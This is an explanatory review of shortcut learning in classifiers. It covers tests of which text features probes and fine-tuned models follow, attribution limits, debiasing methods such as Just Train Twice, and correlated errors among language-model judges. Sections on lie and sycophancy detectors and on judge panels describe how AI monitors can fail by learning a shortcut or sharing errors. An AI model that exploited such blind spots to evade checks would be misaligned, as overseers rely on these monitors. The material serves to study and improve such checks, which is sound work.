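Knowing which features a classifier is likely to follow helps identify the feature behind a disagreement. In 2026, researchers tested this for 37 features of text, each with two values. The features included language (Spanish or English), the presence of code, emotional tone, a planted word, and whether the passage contained a false claim. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier on two of the four possible combinations and tested it on the other two. For example, a classifier trained only on Spanish code and English prose gave English code the same label as English prose, which showed that it had learned to distinguish the languages rather than code from prose.

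They could build 663 of the pairs and trained classifiers on each in both directions (for instance, also on English code and Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the passages had the intended features. Some classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and others were probes trained on its activations, averaged over each passage.

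The researchers measured each contest by the average log-odds in favour of one feature on the two unseen combinations. A value of 3 nats, for example, corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. They found that they could give every feature a single strength s, much like a chess player's rating, such that

margin of feature f over feature g ≈ s_f − s_g

Predicting each pair's result from the results of the other pairs gave the correct winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

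Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters throughout, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies would therefore usually learn another feature instead if that feature always accompanied the lies in its training data.

### Why probes and fine-tuned models differ

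Probes and fine-tuned classifiers often followed different features even when they learned from the same passages. The rank correlation between the two methods' feature strengths was 0.63. Changing the underlying language model mattered much less. In a test on 100 pairs, the probes' ranking correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, and the fine-tuned classifiers' ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.92. Adding a probe to a fine-tuned classifier may therefore expose more shortcuts than fine-tuning a second language model, and a probe takes little compute to train.

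A short calculation explains most of the probes' behaviour. Measure activations from their overall average, and suppose that the first feature moves them by a or −a and the second by b or −b, where a and b are vectors. The two training classes then centre on a + b and −(a + b), so the probe scores a passage by its position along a + b. An unseen passage with the first feature but not the second sits at a − b, and its score is proportional to

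(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the average activations further. A planted word barely changes the average over a long passage, but fine-tuned classifiers relied on planted words much more than that small change would suggest. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes the model attend to these words, but they couldn't establish the cause. A probe on the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, matched the fine-tuned classifiers better than a probe on the passage average.

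Fine-tuned classifiers were also easier to steer than probes. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved them towards it but barely affected the probes. Making the losing feature more extreme, such as turning every sentence into an obvious lie, moved fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 nats on average and probes by about 0.2. This changed which feature won in 58% of close contests with fine-tuning, but in only one of 663 with probes. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, gave similar results for the weak features, except that harmful advice became more competitive. Naming the feature worked well with this model, even for lying.

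Giving each feature a single strength doesn't fully explain which one a classifier learns. A classifier fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned. The strength ranking also held only partly when six features competed at once.

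Training on a third combination, labelled by the weaker feature, moved nearly every classifier towards that feature. In 69% of cases, the shift was large enough for the classifier to label the fourth combination correctly. The training usually failed when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved behaviours such as lying.

An automated AI system did much of the work, and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked, though they found that length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winners no better than chance.

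### Removing a feature from real text

Those experiments created their correlations deliberately. In real data, a feature may predict the label without the model using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automatically separates features the model uses from those that only predict the label. A language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the second sentence, and the method keeps those that statistical tests show to predict a label on two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits.

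The effect of an edit is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the pattern:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A pattern counts as used by the classifier if removing it lowers this probability by more than a set amount on average and the drop is statistically significant.

On MNLI, the process reduced 625 candidates to 10 patterns. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, used six. Both relied on word overlap, and removing its most common form lowered the probability of "implies" by 15 points on average. BERT alone used three patterns associated with contradiction, such as "never" or "always" in the second sentence when the first contains "and" or "but". These three patterns could explain disagreements between the two models.

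The pattern most strongly correlated with its label failed the test on both models. It combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, and had an odds ratio of 10. A strong correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the feature.

Some of the edits were wrong. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits, they found six that had not kept the correct label. If a classifier correctly dropped its old answer completely on those six, they alone would lower the average probability by up to six points. The smallest confirmed effects on BERT were just under seven points, so they are much less secure than the 15-point effect. The process also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so each measured effect is an upper limit for a single pattern. On a collection of online comments, all ten patterns passed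 when removed together with others, but one, the use of interjections, failed for BERT when removed alone.

On film reviews, the edits showed no effect for any of the 13 patterns tested, most of them simple lists of words such as "terrible" or "superb". Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test works, because such words express the sentiment the label is meant to track. But to remove "terrible" and keep a review negative, an editor usually has to put another negative word in its place. A classifier that relied entirely on individual words could then give the same answer, so the result doesn't show that the models ignore them.

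### Why attribution is not enough

Many engineers would start with an attribution method, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input's features. A popular one, SHAP, measures how much adding a feature to different combinations of the others changes the output on average. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether models that make the same prediction also receive similar attributions. It compared four types of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, using only cases where all five made the same prediction.

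In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, a tree-based model and the logistic regression both rated a defendant high-risk. The feature with the highest SHAP attribution was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

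Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove this gap. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value depends only on its weight and how far its value is from the average. A tree-based model can also learn interactions, for example that experience matters more for people with more education, and SHAP then divides the joint effect between the two features. In a controlled test on 20 datasets, the correlation between tree-based and linear models was 0.37, while the correlation between tree-based models with different seeds was exactly 1. The second result is weak evidence, because the tree-based method makes few random choices at its default settings and the copies may have been identical. Small neural networks depend more on the seed, and the correlation between pairs of them was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

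The attribution method also matters. In the main study, which used SHAP, the average correlation differed by 0.26 between the two kinds of pair. With LIME, another common method, the difference was only 0.08 on the five datasets tested. Part of the difference found with SHAP may therefore come from how SHAP describes the models. Two models can also agree on every real case but differ on the artificial combinations of features that SHAP uses. SHAP is then correct to give them different attributions, but the difference may not matter in practice.

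An attribution is therefore best used as a guess to test. If a heat map for recipe A highlights the sand around a cow, the engineer can test the guess by replacing the sand. For the defendant, the engineer could change the age on the record, keep the prior convictions the same, and compare how much each model's risk score changes.

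## Finding and using examples that break a shortcut

An engineer who knows that a classifier relies on the background can retrain it with more weight on photographs that contradict the background rule, such as cows on sand. If the background doesn't always match the animal, the training data already contains some of these photographs, but usually nobody has marked them. The engineer can find them by building a model that relies on the shortcut as heavily as possible. This biased model will label a cow on sand "camel", which contradicts both the training label and the answer of a better model.

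An engineer can find and use examples that break a shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is. But the method fails when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label in the training data, because no training example breaks it. In that case, the engineer needs unlabelled data from a shifted distribution and a method such as DivDis.

### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, started from two observations about how networks learn shortcuts. The first is that a correlated feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digits got only 50% right once colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network trained without the correlation. But a network trained to recognise the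 colours scored almost 100%, so the correlation did not harm it. The second observation is that networks learn the easier feature first. The loss on images that fit the shortcut soon drops to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rises at first and falls only later.

Their method trains a biased network and a corrected one side by side. Each training step has four parts.

1. Both networks label the same batch of training examples.
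2. The biased network learns from a loss that favours examples it already finds easy.
3. The algorithm compares the two networks' losses on each example and computes a weight.
4. The corrected network learns from the ordinary loss multiplied by that weight.

If p is the probability that the biased network gives to an example's training label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. The effect of each example on the network is p^q times what it would be with the ordinary loss, −ln p. At the value Nam and colleagues used, q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual effect and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Examples that follow the shortcut are easy from early on, so they dominate the training.

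The weight for the corrected network is

W = L_B / (L_B + L_C)

where L_B and L_C are the ordinary losses of the biased and the corrected network. Suppose the two networks give these probabilities to the label "cow" partway through training.

| | Cow on grass | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased network's probability** | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| **Corrected network's probability** | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **Biased network's loss** | 0.02 | 3.00 |
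| **Corrected network's loss** | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| **Weight** | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The cow on sand gets about nine times as much weight as the cow on grass. If 5% of the photographs break the shortcut and all the photographs are weighted in this ratio, those 5% carry about a third of the total weight.

On the coloured digits, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 74%, and from 35% to 63% when only one image in 200 broke the shortcut. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing. The training photographs showed each action in its usual place, while the test photographs showed it elsewhere. The method raised accuracy on the test photographs from 52% to 63%.

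The special loss was essential. When the biased network used the ordinary loss, the corrected network scored 49.9% on the digits, no better than without the method. With the ordinary loss, the biased network partly learns the digits as well as the colours, so its mistakes no longer identify the exceptions.

### Committees of biased models

Even with the special loss, the biased network picks up some of the intended feature. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a network trained directly on labels for the shortcut, and found that the biased network followed the shortcut less closely. The few training examples that broke the shortcut were enough to interfere with learning it. The paper also reports that biased models with different initial weights used different parts of a shortcut. When the shortcut was a person's gender,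 one model relied mainly on the lips and another on the hair.

Their solution is to remove the exceptions before the biased network trains. They briefly train a committee of five biased models from different starting weights. Each model votes to drop any example whose label it assigns a probability below a chosen threshold, and the algorithm removes those with a majority of votes. The biased network then trains on the remaining examples, while the corrected network still trains on the full dataset. Using the five models directly as the biased half of Learning from Failure works less well, because each of them gradually learns the intended feature from the exceptions.

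*Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) uses two biased models that choose training examples for each other. It averages their scores over training, which avoids having to choose when to stop.

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) applies a committee to medical images. On one dataset with a 99% correlation, accuracy on images that broke the shortcut rose from 5% with ordinary training to 81%, compared with 64% for Learning from Failure. However, accuracy on images that followed the shortcut fell from 99% to 75%. The method is therefore worth using only if images that break the shortcut are common enough where the classifier will run.

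### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler procedure in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary model for a limited time, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a new model on data that repeats those examples many times. Stopping early matters because a network that trains for long enough also fits the examples that break the shortcut, leaving no errors to collect.

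On Waterbirds, the hardest group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training images. The first model misclassified 87.5% of these images, and they made up 19% of its errors. But roughly half of its errors were waterbirds on water, which follow the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model misclassified them because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. An engineer looking for examples that break the shortcut would therefore have to sort through the errors by hand.

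These extra images were useful for retraining. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group reduced it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

### How much depends on the settings

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, because fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data (labelled examples kept for this purpose) and when they chose them by average accuracy. Group DRO uses the group label of every training example and concentrates on the group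 with the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, by worst group | Waterbirds, by average | CelebA, by worst group | CelebA, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 72.6% | – | 47.2% | – |
| **Learning from Failure** | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| **Group DRO** | 91.4% | – | 88.9% | – |

With well-chosen settings, Just Train Twice comes within eight points of group DRO on both datasets. With settings chosen by average accuracy, both methods do worse than well-tuned ordinary training. Choosing by average accuracy tends to select longer training and weaker regularisation (limits on how closely a network can fit its data), which let the first model fit the exceptions. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) similarly reports that, without group labels for choosing the settings, Just Train Twice beat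 ordinary training on only one of four datasets, a collection of handwritten digits. DivDis depends less on how the settings are chosen. Lee and colleagues report 85.6% on Waterbirds with well-chosen settings and 81.0% with settings chosen by average accuracy, though only 55.0% on CelebA with either.

These methods therefore need group labels, and only someone who knows the shortcut can provide them. An engineer who has identified the shortcut by swapping backgrounds can do this with little effort. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues chose its settings with only 119 labelled images, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

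### Comparing early and late versions of one model

A saved copy from early in training can also serve as the second model. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) presents selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), whose best version overall has four steps.

1. Train a model normally and save a copy partway through.
2. Run both versions on held-out examples, which need no labels yet.
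3. Rank the examples by how much the two lists of probabilities differ, and have people label the top 20, 100 or 500.
4. Use these examples, with equal weight on each class, to adjust only the last layer of the finished model.

LaBonte and colleagues explain the ranking with a simplified model in which the last layer adds up the evidence from two features. Suppose the early version weights the animal 0.2 and the background 0.8, while the finished version weights them 0.6 and 0.4. For a cow on grass, both features point to "cow", so each version scores 1. For a cow on sand, the background counts against "cow", so the early version scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the finished one scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The versions disagree only about the cow on sand, and they would still disagree about it if the finished version were the one that relied more on the background.

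This is an advantage over collecting errors from an early model, which assumes that the early model relies more on the shortcut. On a dataset of online comments where worst-group accuracy fell during training, choosing examples by disagreement gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 65.8% when choosing them by the early model's errors.

SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer on held-out data balanced across groups, which requires group labels, gave 92.4% and 87.0%. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data. That figure must be for their four datasets combined, because even 20 labels are 3.3% of the 600 held-out Waterbirds images. SELF also uses group labels to choose its settings, although 1% of the usual number of group labels was enough.

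The evidence that disagreement itself causes the improvement is weaker. Half of the held-out Waterbirds images break the shortcut, and examples chosen at random gave 91.1%. On CelebA, random examples gave 80.2%, with large variation between runs. Only 2% of the CelebA images that SELF chose showed blond men, compared with 1% of all held-out images. On the online comments, random examples did slightly better, at 80.5%. Part of the benefit probably comes from balancing the classes and retraining on data the network had not already fitted.

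### Blurring the inputs of a single model

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) finds examples that break a shortcut without using a second model or an early copy of the first. Kumar argues that a fully trained network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as the background, and memorises the exceptions one by one. Memorised labels should change more easily when the image is altered, so the test blurs each training image and flags it if the model's label changes.

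On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the images that broke the shortcut, along with 7.3% of land birds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because far more images followed the shortcut, only 169 of the 462 flagged images broke it. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained with equal weight on all four sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups.

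This recovers most of what group labels could achieve, so a second model may be unnecessary for finding the exceptions. But Kumar tested one dataset with one seed and did not compare the method with others under the same conditions. The 80.8% isn't directly comparable with the 86.7% for Just Train Twice, because ordinary training scored 15 points lower in Kumar's experiment than in Liu's. The type of perturbation probably matters too. Blurring leaves a green or blue background recognisable, but it would destroy a shortcut made of fine detail, such as small print, and might then flag the images that follow the shortcut.

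### Mislabelled examples

A biased model also contradicts the label when the label is wrong. Suppose someone labels a cow on grass "camel". If the biased network gives "camel" a probability of 0.02 and the corrected network gives it 0.20, their losses are 3.91 and 1.61, and the example's weight is 0.71. The correctly labelled cow on sand had a weight of 0.77, so Learning from Failure weights the two almost equally. If 1% of the examples break the shortcut and 6% have wrong labels, most highly weighted examples will be mislabelled.

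Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, added wrong labels to standard datasets and found that both Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training as the number of errors grew. The damage depends on how a method sets its weights. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), random labels on 1% of coloured digits made Learning from Failure drop to 63.9%, while Just Train Twice still scored 99.3%.

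Cleaning the labels first can make things worse, because the automatic methods Ahn and Yun tried removed many of the shortcut-breaking examples along with nearly all the wrong labels. They instead give more weight to images on which a biased model is uncertain, regardless of the label, and clean the labels afterwards. A cow on grass mislabelled "camel" should then get little extra weight, because a biased model should be confident about it. On coloured digits, with 1% shortcut-breaking examples and 10% wrong labels, this raised accuracy from 39% to 92%. It works less well if the biased model is confidently wrong about a cow on sand, because that photograph also gets little extra weight.

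In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) give each example the majority label of the examples closest to it in the network's internal features. This assumes that the features group images by class. If they group images by background, a cow on sand could be labeled "camel". Stromberg and colleagues also point out that the version of SELF that selects errors is especially vulnerable to wrong labels, because it keeps the examples with the highest loss. The disagreement version doesn't use labels to choose examples, so a wrong label can't cause an example to be chosen, and labeling the chosen examples carefully can avoid most of the problem.

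### Repairing one shortcut and strengthening another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested what happens when the data contains two shortcuts. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for training classifiers to distinguish city cars from country cars. In training, the background matches the type of car in 95% of pictures, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how many percentage points each method's accuracy dropped from its level on the training mix when one or both cues pointed to the wrong type of car.

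| Method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| **Learning from Failure** | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| **Just Train Twice, first model trained for one epoch** | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| **Just Train Twice, first model trained for two epochs** | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| **Group DRO, labels for background only** | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
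| **Group DRO, labels for both** | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Learning from Failure made the classifier less dependent on the background but more dependent on the object. The shortcut that Just Train Twice weakened depended on whether its first model trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) or two. After one epoch, an ordinary model's answers matched the background in 83% of validation pictures and the object in 61%, so it mostly misclassified pictures with an unusual background. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%, and the errors included more pictures with an unusual object. Giving extra weight to cars on unusual backgrounds also makes the object a relatively better guide to the label, because the object still matches the car in nearly all of those pictures.

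Li and colleagues did better with a method that requires knowing the types of shortcut in advance. For each type, it trains a separate last layer on images altered to break that shortcut, then combines the layers according to which kind of alteration a new image resembles. It lost 2.1 points on misleading backgrounds, 2.7 on misleading objects and 5.9 on both.

### Checking that a repair worked

Just Train Twice would look like a success on UrbanCars if judged by worst-group accuracy alone. In the worst group, where both cues mislead, the one-epoch version cut the loss in accuracy from 69 points to 40, even though it relied slightly more on the object cue. Engineers should therefore measure the loss in accuracy separately for each known shortcut, with the others still pointing to the right answer. They should also report accuracy on pictures that follow all the shortcuts, since the medical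 committee lost 24 points there.

The test pictures must be separate from those used to choose the settings, and the rarest group must contain enough of them. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about six points. Repeating the repair with several seeds shows how much of the gain is luck, and running it with the same number of randomly chosen examples shows whether finding the shortcut-breaking ones made any difference.

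The background swap tests the repair more directly. If the repair worked, moving the animals in new photographs to their usual ground should change recipe A's answers hardly more often than pasting them onto another patch of the same ground. To look for shortcuts that nobody has named, the engineer can compare the original and repaired models on shifted data and examine the photographs that only the original gets right. If many of these share a feature, such as an unusual object beside the animal, the repair may have strengthened another shortcut.

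## Detecting shortcuts that all the models share

If every classifier in a panel relies on the same shortcut, the errors it causes never appear among the disagreements. This is false agreement, in which two models give the same wrong answer. An engineer can measure how often it happens with labelled data. Without labels, an engineer can sometimes prove that false agreement happens, but can't rule it out from the models' answers alone.

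### False agreement and correlated errors

When there are only two classes, two models that are both wrong about an input must have given it the same label. Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' error rates and F the share of inputs on which both are wrong. If we count an error as 1 and a right answer as 0, the correlation between the models' errors is

ρ = (F − p₁p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The product p₁p₂ is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the square root is the product of the two standard deviations. Solving for F gives the rate of false agreement:

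F = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose one model errs on 10% of inputs and the other on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of inputs. If the better model errs only where the weaker one does, both are wrong on 5%, the maximum possible. The rate of false agreement can therefore differ tenfold between pairs of models with the same accuracies. At that maximum, the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) is 0.69, and it can't go higher because the error rates differ. With a correlation of 0.3, both models are wrong on about 2.5% of inputs, so comparing them would miss about half of the better model's errors.

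At the coastal farm, a quarter of the photographs show cows on sand. Two classifiers that rely only on the background each err on 25% of the photographs, and their errors have a correlation of one. The formula puts the rate at which both err at 6.25% + 18.75% = 25%, so the models share every error and never disagree.

With more than two classes, two models can both be wrong but give different labels. F is then an upper limit, and the engineer has to multiply it by the fraction of inputs misclassified by both models that get the same wrong label from each.

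### Fifteen language models judging claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured false agreement between language models that judged whether claims were true. False agreement is the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. They used 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J). The claims came from five datasets: short factual statements, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, yes/no questions about a passage, pairs of texts in which one may imply the other, and film reviews with a claim about their sentiment.

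Each model's verdict on a claim was measured in two ways. The first used its text answer, measured by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second used a probe trained on the model's activations for labelled claims. A mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average activation for false claims to the average for true ones, and a logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the same activations.

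The text answers were "Yes" too often. At a cutoff of 50%, two models jointly accepted 30.2% of the false claims on average. For a fairer comparison, Gorbett and colleagues changed the cutoff so that the text answers accepted as many claims as the probes did. The table splits the resulting false agreement into the two terms of the formula, as percentages of the false claims.

| Verdicts compared | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | False agreement |
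|---|---|---|---|
| **Text answers, matched to mass-mean probes** | 9.3 | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| **Mass-mean probes** | 5.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| **Text answers, matched to logistic probes** | 10.5 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| **Logistic probes** | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The probes shared fewer errors almost entirely because they made fewer errors overall. Their errors were at least as correlated as the text answers' errors (0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matched text answers). The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the text answers were produced without such training. Even so, comparing two probes revealed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

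Engineers often pair models from different families in the hope that their errors will be independent. With mass-mean probes, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A lower correlation reduces only one of the two terms in the formula. Two of the families also had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the false agreement rate for logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families.

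Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer learns much more from measuring a pair's errors than from knowing who made the models.

### A lower bound that needs no labels

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some false agreement without labels. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

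Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, but the lower bound is 6% because it counts only the six cases where the models contradict themselves. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, and their answers are as consistent as they would be if the models were right, so the error can't be detected from the answers alone.

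No further analysis of the answers could find those four, because the models' answers would be the same if the other claim in a pair were the true one, even though a correct agreement would then be a shared error. The false-agreement rate can't exceed the rate at which both models accept the same claim, but the answers set no tighter upper limit. If both models accept the same claim in 90 of the 100 pairs, any false-agreement rate from 6% to 90% is possible.

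The bound works best when models accept too many claims. Gorbett and colleagues computed it on four of their datasets, leaving out the one about misconceptions because building its pairs would have required labels. For text answers at the 50% cutoff, the bound accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, and for 30% to 78% after they corrected for the excess of "Yes" answers. For probes, it accounted for 5% to 77%. They trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which made contradictions rarer. The worst case was mass-mean probes on questions about a passage, where both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in 73% of the false agreements.

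Whether the bound catches a shared shortcut depends on the answers the shortcut produces. Two models that accept any statement about a familiar city would accept both "Krasnodar is in Russia" and "Krasnodar is not in Russia", and this contradiction would expose the shortcut. Two models that always take the first number in a sentence to be the larger one would accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and reject its negation. Their answers would be as consistent as those of models that can compare numbers.

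### How often language models make the same mistake

Other recent studies have found strongly correlated errors in language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

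Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. This is a problem when one model grades another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated less accurate models for this reason.

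Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such correlations do to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the collection on which McCoy and colleagues had trained their 100 BERT models. For each pair, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula given earlier for correlated evaluators, the panel was therefore worth this many independent votes:

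9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind could raise this to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

Agreement among all nine judges was also weak evidence that they were right. They gave the same answer to 319 of the sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using just the best judge from each family did not help, because those seven judges were equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the strongest models, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect more accurate models to make more independent errors.

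Different models in a panel can also produce nearly the same text. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models to assess fictional psychotherapy cases. Measured by how much they differed in meaning, the sixteen assessments of a case were equivalent to 1.69 distinct ones, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. The cases have several defensible readings, so the result shows that the assessments lacked variety but not that the models shared an error.

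Disagreement between models does not reveal the errors they share, as a study of survey responses shows. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Much of this shared error was the same in every country, so Zerhoudi used the real answers from seven countries to estimate it for each question, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement between the models did not change, because subtracting the same number from every model's estimate does not affect the differences between them.

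The shared error also cancels when a researcher subtracts one country's estimate from another's, so disagreement detected errors in these differences better than errors in single estimates. It ranked an invalid difference above a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single estimates.

### Why models make the same mistake

Most of these studies show only that models err on the same inputs, not that a particular feature causes the errors. A shared shortcut is one of several possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same input.

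| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| **Hard input** | Check whether the errors are still correlated among inputs of equal difficulty |
| **One tempting wrong option** | Replace that option and see whether the models still err together |
| **Missing information** | Supply the information |
| **False statement in common training text** | Ask about the same fact in different words, which should leave the error in place |
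| **Faulty answer key** | Have people answer without seeing the key or the models' answers |
| **Shared shortcut** | Change the suspected feature but keep the correct answer the same, which should change the models' answers |

Models' errors can be correlated even when the models don't share a shortcut, because some examples are harder than others. Suppose half the photographs in a collection are sharp and every model classifies them correctly, while the other half are so blurred that each model misclassifies 40% of them, independently of the others. Each model then misclassifies 20% of the whole collection, and two models are both wrong on 8%, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole collection. The correlation between their errors is 0.25.

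Kohli tested this explanation by sorting the sentence pairs according to how much people disagreed about them. This measure of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. Even among pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. However, pairs that people find easy can still be hard for language models. When all nine judges were wrong, 51% of their answers were "contradiction", which was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the pairs. The judges may share a cue that leads them to answer "contradiction", but Kohli did not identify one.

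Models may appear to share errors because the answer key is wrong, which is the most benign explanation. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) checked this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 15 models that estimated quantities from tiny fractions to enormous numbers. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65, even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not its main source.

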